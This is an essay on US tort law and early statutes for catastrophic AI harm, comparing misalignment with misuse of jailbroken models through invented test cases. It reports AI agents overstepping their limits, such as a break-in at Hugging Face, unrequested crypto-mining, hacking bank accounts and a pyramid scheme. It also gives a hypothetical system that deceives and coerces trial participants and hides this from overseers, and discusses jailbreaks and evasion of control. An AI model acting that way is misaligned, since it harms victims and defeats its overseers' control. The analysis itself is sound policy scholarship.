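# How the law treats catastrophic AI harm from misalignment and from the misuse of jailbroken models

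## Misalignment, misuse and the parts of a legal rule

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can contribute to a disaster in two ways. It may pursue a goal, or use a means, that neither its developer nor its user intended, which researchers call misalignment. Or a person may deliberately use it to cause harm, which is misuse. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a person who wants serious help with a crime usually needs a jailbreak, an input or modification that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Until recently, only the general law of crime and compensation applied to either. In 2023 and 2024, lawmakers in the United States and Europe began to write definitions of large-scale AI harm into statutes. A few words in a rule can determine whether it covers misalignment, misuse or both.

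Researchers define misalignment differently, and the differences would matter in a statute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a propensity to act in conflict with human intentions, values or norms, where the intentions may be those of developers, users, a community or society. A jailbroken model does what its user wants and what its developer tried to prevent. Every successful jailbreak is therefore also a case of misalignment if only the developer's intention counts, but it is only misuse if misalignment requires behaviour that neither the developer nor the user intended. This narrower definition is more useful for sorting legal cases.

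*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts cases by whether the user intends harm (misuse) or the AI system does (misalignment). It puts harm that a system causes without "knowing" it in a separate class, mistakes. For example, an agent running a power grid might burn out a line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance. Separating mistakes from misalignment makes sense for engineers, who would fix the two problems differently, but a court seems unlikely to give the distinction much weight. The paper concedes that its notion of knowing is very expansive, and people lose electricity whether or not the system knew.

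Loss of control is narrower than misalignment. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition of Bengio and colleagues, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. By that standard, which not every statute uses, an agent that misbehaves for a few days until an engineer switches it off was misaligned but never out of control.

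*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) repeats an explanation from earlier research for why jailbreaks work. A model's ability to do a task can conflict with its safety constraints, and its safety training may not carry over to every area in which it has skills. Both are weaknesses in the developer's product, even if it takes a hostile user to expose them.

Misalignment and misuse can look identical to the victims. A cyberattack that shuts down a hospital harms the same patients whether a criminal ordered it or an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools with little supervision) came up with it while doing something else. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) mentions both kinds of event in one paragraph: an OpenAI agent's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face and state-sponsored hackers' use of Anthropic's model Claude. He then asks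 who should pay when models go wrong.

### Three test cases

We can compare laws by applying them to three invented cases. In each, a single incident involving a frontier model, one of the most powerful general-purpose AI systems, kills 60 people and causes $1.2 billion in property damage.

In the directed attack, a person jailbreaks the model, sets it to work on a cyberattack and supervises the work. In the undirected attack, the model carries out the same cyberattack with the same results, though its user gave it a lawful task and nobody asked for an attack. In the weapon-help case, a person jailbreaks the model, gets its expert help with a biological weapon and then uses the weapon.

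| | Directed attack | Undirected attack | Weapon help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wants the harm | The person who jailbroke the model | No human being | The person who jailbroke the model |
| What the model does | Carries out the attack under supervision | Carries out the attack unasked | Gives expert help |
| Who or what takes the last step | The model | The model | The person |
| Another person's crime between developer and deaths | Yes | No | Yes |

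### What a rule has to settle

A rule about harm has to specify who is legally responsible, what conduct it covers, what state of mind it requires, how the conduct must have caused the harm, and how large the harm must be.

Only a person or a company can be held legally responsible. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) states that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, treats AI systems as objects, which cannot bear legal responsibility however autonomously they behave. This hardly matters for the directed attack, because there is a human attacker. In the undirected attack, the only candidates are the user and the developer, neither of whom wanted the attack.

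The conduct a rule regulates can decide a case before the question of blame arises. A ban on using AI to attack computer systems covers the directed attack but fits the undirected one poorly, because no one used the model to attack anything. A duty on developers to test and secure their models can apply in all three cases.

States of mind range from intention through recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) to negligence (falling short of reasonable care). Under strict liability, the defendant's state of mind does not matter. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) examines criminal liability, mainly under English law. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to make lots of money, and the agent organises an illegal pyramid scheme. Krook finds nobody clearly liable, because the user intended no crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the agent has no legal personality.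 If a user jailbreaks an agent to commit a crime, the user is plainly guilty, and the developer faces at most a claim of criminal negligence. Across five scenarios with four possible defendants each, Krook counts one clear case of liability out of 20, ten that depend on knowledge, intention or negligence, and nine with no liability.

That count gives equal weight to invented scenarios, so it illustrates a gap without measuring it. Krook also seems to overstate the claim that developers cannot foresee misaligned behaviour. Krook's own examples include an Alibaba agent that started mining cryptocurrency during training without being told to. After a few published incidents of that kind, a developer will struggle to argue that the next one was unforeseeable. Foreseeability would not prove intention, but it could support a finding of recklessness or negligence.

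Causation favours the developer in the misuse cases (the directed attack and weapon help) but not in the undirected attack. Lawyers first ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and then whether a later event broke the chain of causation. The standard example of such an event is another person's deliberate crime, which American lawyers call a superseding cause. A crime of this kind comes between the developer and the deaths in both misuse cases, but not in the undirected attack. A prosecutor would therefore much prefer the directed attack, which has an obvious culprit, while a lawyer who wants to sue the developer might well prefer the undirected one.

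Causation is a further difficulty when a model helps an attacker with a weapon, because the attacker might have succeeded without it. Researchers call the added ability uplift, and Bengio and colleagues describe studies that measure it by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have, for example, only the internet. Under a statute that requires a "material contribution" from the model, no one has to prove that the model was the sole cause, but someone still has to show that its help made a difference.

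The scale of harm matters mostly under the new statutes. A single death is enough for a homicide charge or a lawsuit. California's SB 53, for example, defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The test cases exceed both thresholds, so none is excluded by scale alone.

Lawmakers can combine these parts into four kinds of tool. Duties before harm require a developer to test a model, secure it or publish a safety plan. They apply even if nothing goes wrong, so nobody needs to find a culprit, and the dispute is over which risks the developer must look for. Duties to report require the developer to tell the authorities about an incident, which works only if the statute covers that kind of incident and the developer notices it. Civil liability makes someone compensate the victims. A lone attacker will not have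 $1.2 billion, so even in the misuse cases the families will seek compensation from the developer. Criminal law punishes offenders, and for serious offences it nearly always requires a guilty mind.

A legislature can choose several of these options at once. In autumn 2026 US senators of both parties pressed for both civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. As Law360 summarised it, the liability would be for "the misuse of these systems" and would encourage companies to combat attacks by "rogue AI agents". That summary does not separate misuse from misalignment, but a rule can cover one without the other. Krook proposes a criminal offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's guardrails, which would cover the attacker in the directed attack and in weapon help, possibly before anyone died, but would not cover the undirected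 attack.

### Mixed cases

Shah and colleagues warn that their categories overlap, and imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also allows for misuse that enables misalignment. Courts will probably first see more ordinary cases that combine the two.

Suppose a person jailbreaks a model to steal a hospital's records, and while stealing them the model disables the hospital's equipment and patients die. The user intended only the theft. Krook would hold the user responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if the user foresaw it as a possible outcome, but not for an unrelated crime that the user neither intended nor foresaw. English law is now more lenient. The foresight test comes from a 1985 case, *Chan Wing-Siu*, and the UK Supreme Court abandoned it in *R v Jogee*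 in 2016. Foresight is now only evidence of intention. The more a model acts beyond its user's instructions, the harder it is to hold the user responsible for the worst of the harm as an intended crime.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) approaches the same problem through the law on human agents, people who act on someone else's behalf. It distinguishes the "errant tool", which exceeds its user's wishes, from the "bad tool", which helps a bad user do more harm. These correspond roughly to misalignment and misuse. Instructions to a human agent are never complete, so the law lets the agent fill the gaps with what they can reasonably understand the job to require. An agent given $100 to send a document overnight may choose the carrier, but one who spends $150 may owe the extra $50. A software agent cannot owe money, so the cost of anything it does beyond its instructions falls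 on the user, the developer or a stranger, and the analogy to human agents does not determine which.

In another kind of mixed case, the user's intention is clear but the adequacy of the safeguards is in doubt. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) lists "harmful compliance", meaning help with clearly dangerous requests, as a form of misalignment, alongside deception and power-seeking. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, similarly treat vulnerability to jailbreaks as something a developer would have to eliminate before calling a model aligned in that respect. On this view, when a model helps someone build a weapon, the user has misused the model and the model's alignment has also failed. The developer will stress the user's crime, and the victims' lawyers will stress the poor training. Both descriptions can be true, so a statute that makes liability depend on choosing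 one of them is likely to cause long disputes.

Sometimes investigators will be unable to establish whether an AI agent followed its user's orders, departed from them or had been jailbroken. Krook gives the example of a user who hides behind false identities and leaves no record of the conversation. Krook thinks a negligence case against the developer would also be hard to prove in that situation.

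There is some evidence of how ordinary people divide responsibility in such cases, which matters because courts draw on common sense when choosing among causes. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave each of about 160 people one of three stories about an AI system that hacks bank accounts, and asked them to rate each party's causal role from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user 82 and the AI 62. When the user had only asked for money and the AI chose to hack, they rated the AI about 80 and the user 51. The ratings hardly changed when the AI had also chosen the goal, with the AI at 78 and the user at 48.

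A further experiment added the developer. In one version, the developer had learned from its own tests that the system could attack banks, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. Participants rated this developer's causal role about as high as the malicious user's, and thought the developer was better able than anyone else to foresee the harm. If jurors reason like this, a jailbreaker's crime will not automatically clear the developer of liability. However, the participants were British and American online volunteers who had no instructions from a judge, and the stories involved lost money but no deaths. None of the stories covered the hospital example, in which the user picks a harmful goal and the AI goes further.

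### When alignment makes misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that better alignment may not reduce the dangers of both misalignment and misuse, even if jailbreaks expose a gap in alignment. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system better than humans at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned AGI might seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal, and eventually take control from humanity. If an AGI reliably does what its operators want, the operators gain that power, whoever they are. Misuse on the largest scale requires a reliable system, because nobody can carry out an elaborate plan with one that keeps pursuing something else.

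They also examine techniques already in use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model toward the ones they prefer, usually to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Training for harmlessness helps prevent misuse. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes the model more useful to a criminal who gets past the safeguards, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a model without that training would be much less dangerous to begin with. Representation engineering steers a model by changing its internal activity. It gives fine control to anyone with access to the model's internals, so a developer, or a thief with a copy of the model, could use it to replace good aims with bad ones.

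They think the tradeoff depends on the methods used, and that developers can avoid part of it. If an AGI were aligned with the interests of everyone who matters morally, and not just with its operators, the operators could not use it to exploit others. Partial alignment might be enough to prevent a takeover without giving anyone precise control. They also recommend research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable under hostile inputs, and on ways to contain a model without relying on its goals. They say that even an unavoidable tradeoff would not be reason enough to give up on alignment.

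The argument is speculative, as they admit, and rests on a few techniques. I would put most weight on a conflict they find between two goals of safety researchers.

Researchers want AI systems to resist misuse and to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct the systems' goals. These aims can conflict, because a system that accepts correction from its rightful overseers may also accept it from whoever takes their place.

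Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about law and policy than about technical measures. They argue that independent risk assessments before release, compulsory reporting of the developer's safety case, clearer liability and checks on customers' identities would all plausibly lower the risk of either misalignment or misuse without raising the other. They reach no conclusion about publishing a model's weights. Doing so gives more people the chance to misuse the model and makes aligned deployment harder to ensure, but it also lets independent researchers study the model and keeps power from concentrating in a few hands.

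## Negligence, product liability and strict liability before AI statutes

Most American states have no statute on catastrophic AI harm. If a model caused a disaster in one of them, the victims would have to sue under tort law, which judges have developed case by case and which varies by state. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, analyses the liability of developers whose models "inflict, or are used to inflict" large-scale harm. The two halves of that phrase correspond to misalignment and misuse. Tort law has no separate rules for them, so a court would ask the same questions in both scenarios, but different questions would be difficult to answer in each.

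*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) finds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Product liability may apply if a state's courts regard a model as a product. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would help victims most, but courts would have to stretch it to cover AI.

### Duty, breach and factual cause

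To win a negligence case, an injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it. They must also show that the breach in fact caused the injury, and that the connection between the two was close enough for legal liability.

A duty of care is usually easy to establish. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and owes this duty to anyone foreseeably at risk, even without a contract. In one of their examples, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. In another, a developer releases a model without effective safeguards, and a criminal uses it to write a destructive computer worm. They think the developer is plausibly liable in both cases.

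The exceptions differ between the two scenarios. In misuse cases, judges sometimes rule that a business has no duty to guard against bad customers. Car dealers, for example, need not check whether a buyer has a driving licence. In misalignment cases, the exceptions concern harm that is only financial or emotional. A customer cheated by a salesman can sue for fraud, but if an AI sales agent does the same thing, no person has committed fraud, and negligence law covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole" and wants courts to create a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it. The deaths and property damage in the three test cases fall under the ordinary duty, but the emptied bank accounts might not.

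Under Judge Learned Hand's test for breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Courts rarely have a figure for P, so they rely on experts, safety statutes and what other companies in the industry do.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks negligence is almost useless against a developer whose model someone has jailbroken. In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), he imagines that OpenAI does all the standard training, testing and evaluation before releasing a model, and that someone then jailbreaks the model to run a massive internet scam. He expects OpenAI to escape liability, even if its engineers knew the guardrails were unlikely to hold.

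A developer can be negligent even if it follows industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court found tugboat owners negligent for not equipping their tugs with working radios, although few tugs had them. But radios were available to those owners, whereas no available safeguard stops every jailbreak. A victim of misuse would have a stronger claim based on a precaution the developer could have taken, such as watching for suspicious use, checking who its customers were or delaying the release.

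Weil doubts that a court would consider the last of these. When a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. He argues that a court would likewise examine a developer's precautions but not the decision to release a poorly understood system. Ramakrishnan replies that negligence law does cover such decisions. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He adds that people accept the ordinary risks of driving but have never agreed to accept those of unpredictable AI systems.

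Ramakrishnan is right that the law allows the argument, but it may be hard to win because *Lance* concerned a drug unfit for every patient, whereas a frontier model is useful to many people.

A victim of misalignment has a further problem proving breach, because nobody may be able to explain why the model behaved as it did. Under an existing doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), if an accident is of a kind that normally results from carelessness, a jury may infer carelessness without further proof. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar "behavioral malfunction doctrine", under which a victim who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could put the case to a jury without any other evidence of breach. He suggests that a malfunction could be defined as behaviour that would be a crime if a human did it, as behaviour that violates clear expectations of safety, or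 as behaviour that goes against the developer's own intentions.

He is mainly concerned with misbehaving chatbots and agents, but two of these definitions would also cover many jailbreaks. A cyberattack is a crime whether or not a user asked for it, and no developer intends its model to help with a biological weapon. A court that adopted either definition would have to decide whether a successful jailbreak is itself evidence of carelessness.

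Factual cause is also difficult to prove in both scenarios, but for different reasons. Besides proving uplift, the families in the weapon-help case must prove that better safeguards would have stopped the attacker. The developer will say that the attacker would have found another jailbreak or another model. In the undirected attack, the model plainly did the damage, but the families must still prove that the developer's particular failure made a difference. If the developer skipped a round of safety tests, for example, they must show that the tests would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have held the model back.

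According to Ramakrishnan, Weil thinks the opacity of AI models will make it very hard to prove that a breach of duty caused the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement when a defendant has clearly been careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after taking twice the maximum dose of a drug. The scientific evidence was not enough to establish for certain that the overdose caused the disease. The court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a judge or jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. This would help victims of either misalignment or misuse, but only if they already had strong evidence of breach.

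### When a crime breaks the chain

In the two misuse cases, the developer will argue that the attacker's crime was a superseding cause. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to accept this defence only if the defendant could not have foreseen the crime. Ramakrishnan cites two precedents that show how much the outcome depends on the facts.

In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the widow of a man killed by the anthrax letters of 2001 alleged that the anthrax had come from a government laboratory with poor security. Florida's Supreme Court held that anyone who keeps such material has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued the makers of the fertiliser in the bomb. A federal appeals court ruled against the victims, holding that the makers could not have foreseen the bombing and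 that it therefore broke the chain of causation.

A developer that lets someone steal a dangerous model looks much like the laboratory, while one that sells access to millions of people, including a terrorist, looks more like the fertiliser company. But the developer will find it much harder to claim that it didn't foresee the attack, because developers publish tests of whether their models can help with biological weapons. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them could.

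Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, a crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because such a crime was likely. Safeguards against jailbreaks exist to stop people from using a model to do harm, so if a developer was careless about them, a jailbreaker's attack is the risk it should have reduced.

Judges can still refuse to impose liability because they think it would be bad policy, as they often have with gun makers. Congress also gave the gun industry broad statutory protection in 2005. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to split over liability for AI misuse, as they have over gun makers' liability for mass shootings. RAND's primer likewise finds that developers face significant liability exposure for misuse, and that there is considerable uncertainty about how each state's courts would treat it.

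Even if victims defeat the superseding-cause defence, they may not recover all their losses. Asked whom victims would sue if several companies had built and modified a model, Weil explained in the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024) that in some states they can collect the whole judgment from any responsible party, while in others each party pays only a share based on its fault. The jailbreaker is also a responsible party, so if a jury in one of the latter states puts 90 percent of the fault on an attacker who has no money, the families will receive only a tenth of their losses. The undirected attack involves no jailbreaker, and a user who gave the model a lawful task is unlikely to bear much of the fault.

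### Product liability

Product liability makes sellers pay for injuries from defective products. Its advantage for victims is that some versions do not require proof of carelessness. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. The trial court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an early chatbot case, held that a chatbot is one, and a Missouri appeals court held the same of Lyft's ride-hailing app. (The European Union has answered the question by legislation, which counts software as a product.)

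Victims of harm from an AI model would usually have to claim a defect in its design. A claim that something went wrong in making a particular item hardly fits a model, because every copy has the same flaw. Courts use two tests for design defects. Under the risk-utility test, a jury weighs the risks of the design against its benefits and considers whether a safer alternative was feasible. Under the consumer-expectations test, it asks whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

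The consumer expectations test suits misalignment much better than misuse. A user who gives an agent a lawful task does not expect it to attack a hospital, whereas a jailbreaker gets what he wanted. In the Oklahoma City case, the court rejected the victims' defect claim because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan thinks the court considered the wrong person's expectations, since bystanders were the ones hurt, but some courts have reasoned this way.

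The risk-utility test can work for both misalignment and misuse, though it focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. Training produces a model's weights by trial and error, so a jury may struggle to imagine an "alternative design". Some of the most useful precautions against misuse are also not part of the model. If a developer's staff ignore signs that a customer is planning an attack, they have been careless, but their carelessness doesn't make the model any more defective.

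Product liability also generally requires a sale or other commercial distribution, so it generally does not cover harm from a stolen model or from one that a company uses only internally. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence would cover an incident like the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face, but product liability would not. He therefore thinks product liability can supplement negligence but cannot replace it.

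Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns that liability for malfunctions could penalize developers for adding safety measures. A product malfunctions, in the legal sense, if it fails to do what its maker evidently intended. For an ordinary device, the maker's specifications define that intention. AI developers tend to give safety measures goals such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content", so any harm that gets through is a departure from what they intended. The developer would be strictly liable for every failure, however careful it had been, which Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax" on safety measures. For example, a company that installs a filter against weapons questions would be liable whenever someone defeats it with a jailbreak, while a company with no filter could say that its model had worked as intended.

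### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Under strict liability, someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a tiger must pay for the resulting injuries, no matter how careful they were. Weil and Porcaro want the law to treat the most advanced AI the same way. A victim would not need to identify a precaution the developer failed to take, which is the hardest part of a misalignment case. Weil thinks the rule would also be easier to apply, because judges and juries would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care when nobody knows how to make a powerful system safe. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would impose strict liability on frontier developers. Its summary describes help with a bioweapon as "exactly the kind of risk the law has always treated as abnormally dangerous".

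That overstates the precedents. Courts have applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, but have generally refused to apply it to those who sell them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a gun case, Oregon's Supreme Court said that the danger must come from the activity itself, not from improper use of the product. The existing doctrine is therefore easier to extend to the undirected attack than to either misuse case. The Restatement's latest version also excludes activities in common use, which could matter if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers, as Ramakrishnan expects. A legislature could extend the rule despite both limits.

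Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability should not apply, at least to misuse in general. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into someone's crypto wallet. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, even though people want such a model to teach well. Developers receive only part of the benefit their models bring to society, so if they have to pay for all the harm, they will hold back abilities that do more good than harm.

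Weil answers that governments can directly subsidise any wider benefits AI brings, as they already do with billions of dollars, and that liability will mostly push developers to make their models much safer when they can do so without making them much less useful. Ramakrishnan finds subsidies too blunt. If a user asked for code with both innocent and criminal uses, even a heavily subsidised developer would make its model refuse, because it would lose little by refusing and could be sued for complying.

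A narrower rule would cover only abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. It would exclude the programming example and include the weapon-help case. Hacking is a less clear case. A model that can attack a power grid unaided seems to qualify, but defenders need models that can find weaknesses in complicated software. Ramakrishnan argues that a court could draw the line only by weighing risks against benefits, which would amount to a negligence analysis. This objection is weaker against a statute, which can list the capabilities it covers.

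Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, propose negligence for some uses and harms, and product liability, strict liability or special legislation for others. In 2024 the American Law Institute began *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to derive principles from existing tort law. The project, in which Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are both taking part, may eventually give judges some guidance.

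### Damages after a near miss

Even strict liability cannot make a company pay more than it has, so a developer that might cause a trillion-dollar catastrophe has little financial reason to care whether the damage would be one trillion dollars or five. Weil proposes charging developers for the risk before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation for the actual harm.

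Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives an example. A company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe too large to insure, with average damage of $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

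0.002 × $1,000 billion = $2 billion.

Divided among 100 people, that is $20 million each in punitive damages, in addition to the $100,000.

Punitive damages for near misses charge developers the right amount only if near misses are common enough. A 0.2 percent risk means one catastrophe in 500 such deployments. If each deployment also led to one near miss, courts would make 500 awards of $2 billion, totaling the full $1 trillion cost of the catastrophe. If only one deployment in ten did so, developers would pay a tenth of the cost of the risk, unless juries raised each award to $20 billion. But Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to stop at about $10 billion, and many developers could not pay the difference. Weil accepts this limit. He calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount.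 If there are only ten near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages are unlikely to deter the worst risks.

Current law would not allow the award. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and Weil concedes that victims could rarely prove either. The US Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional, and the ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. He thinks state courts could relax the recklessness requirement, but that legislation would be quicker and would let developers know their liability in advance.

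It is also unclear how a jury would arrive at a figure like 0.2 percent. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. In Weil's view, the jury's errors would not matter much as long as its estimates were not consistently too high or too low.

Weil's clinical trial example involves misalignment, but his proposals also cover misuse. He wants developers to be strictly liable if their models help with a cyberattack or a bioweapon, even if they used the best safeguards available. He thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a weapon with a modified version of a model whose weights Meta had published. He would not extend liability to more remote effects. If Meta's publication helped Chinese companies catch up, and OpenAI rushed out an unsafe model in response, the victims could not sue Meta.

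He also distinguishes AI from guns. Nobody can make a gun that works for self-defence but not for murder, whereas developers can at least try to build models that refuse to help criminals.

Punitive damages for near misses should in principle work for misuse as well. Suppose a jailbroken model helps an amateur make a pathogen that infects five people and then dies out. A jury could award punitive damages for the epidemic that the developer was lucky to avoid. But the risk of that epidemic would be harder to estimate than the risk in the clinical trial, where the failure revealed something about the system, because a failed attack might reveal only that the attacker was incompetent.

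### Bankruptcy, contracts and hidden warnings

The harms in the three test cases are small enough for ordinary compensation to cover. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, and tort awards tend to be somewhat lower. At the regulators' figure, 60 deaths and $1.2 billion in property damage come to about $1.8 billion, well within Weil's $10 billion limit for insurance. Bankruptcy becomes a problem with larger disasters.

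Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer better than strict liability does. Under negligence, a careful developer does not have to pay, so taking care protects it from ruin. Under strict liability, the catastrophe ruins the developer however careful it was. He illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets, faces a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table are derived from his figures.

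| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected loss if always liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic programme, which costs it $60 million in total, compared with $75 million for the advanced one and $205 million for the comprehensive one. Under negligence, the result depends on how much care the court requires. If the advanced programme is enough to avoid liability, the developer will choose it, since it then costs $50 million. But under Hand's formula, the developer should choose the comprehensive programme, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected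 harm. If the court requires that programme, the developer is better off choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

By Ramakrishnan's own numbers, negligence gives the developer a large enough incentive only for the advanced programme, though he says the incentive is significant for either of the better programmes. Neither rule would produce the safest outcome unless the developer had more to lose.

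Compulsory insurance is one way to change that. Weil would require developers to carry more coverage as their models became more dangerous. A developer that could not find an insurer or raise enough capital to cover the risk itself could not deploy the model. Van der Merwe and colleagues are doubtful, because the risks are so uncertain and large that insurers may refuse to cover them. They conclude that tort law can support regulation but not replace it.

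Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, would give tort law a narrow role and leave more to contracts. Ball acknowledges in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that tort liability applies unless a statute removes it, and that no American law shields software in general from it. A developer and a business customer can sensibly use a contract to agree in advance who pays if an agent exceeds its instructions. But contracts do much less for the victims in the test cases, who never agreed to anything. The developer's contract with the hospital's attacker, or with the user in the undirected attack, cannot take away a patient's right to sue.

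A more troubling objection is that liability may discourage developers from looking for danger. The best evidence that harm was foreseeable may be the developer's own tests in a misuse case, or an internal report of an earlier incident in a misalignment case. Either could also persuade a jury to award punitive damages. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer that publishes its model's weights keeps no record of what people do with them, so victims will find it harder to prove that an attacker used that model. The law of causation therefore favors the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, however, the developer must at least consider that a jury may find the release itself careless.

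Weil's proposal would increase the temptation to hide problems, because a single embarrassing incident could cost billions. Weil recognises the related danger that the cheapest ways to prevent small failures may do little to prevent large ones.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues, by contrast, that good documentation and transparency reduce a developer's exposure to liability. That is plausible if the developer's records show that it fixed the problems it found, but less so if they show that it knew of a problem and released the model anyway.

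Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require developers to investigate and document risks, treat that work as evidence of reasonable care, or replace negligence with strict liability for certain risks. Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would help much, because proof of what a company knew would still increase the damages. He wants government bodies or independent experts to check, before anyone is hurt, that developers are looking for the risks and reducing them.

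## The first American definitions, 2023 to 2024

Lawmakers can avoid some of the uncertainty of tort law by naming in advance the dangers that a developer must look for. The first American attempt was federal. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which among other things required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. Its key term was "dual-use foundation model". This meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples of what such a model might do:

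- make it substantially easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
- permit the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

Helping someone build a weapon is misuse, evading human control is a classic fear about misalignment, and a cyberattack could be either. The order did not need to separate misuse from misalignment, because its definition depended on what a model could do, regardless of who wanted it done. Even the example about human control is ambiguous, since a model could "permit" the evasion of oversight by deceiving its developer or by helping a user deceive an inspector.

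The order also anticipated jailbreaks. Its definition covered models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against dangerous use, so a developer could not avoid it by arguing that a model that refuses questions about weapons does not perform well at weapons tasks. The definition applied to the model's underlying ability, which a jailbreak can expose. It also covered a model that someone could easily modify to gain a dangerous ability. This matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, since anyone with the skill can then retrain it. The safeguards clause mentions only users who take advantage of a model, so it addressed misuse and did little about misalignment.

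These definitions led only to reporting requirements. The Commerce Department had to make developers report their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for a system's flaws. Until official testing guidance appeared, developers had to include the results of any tests they had run of a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or copy itself. Under an interim threshold, reporting applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data.

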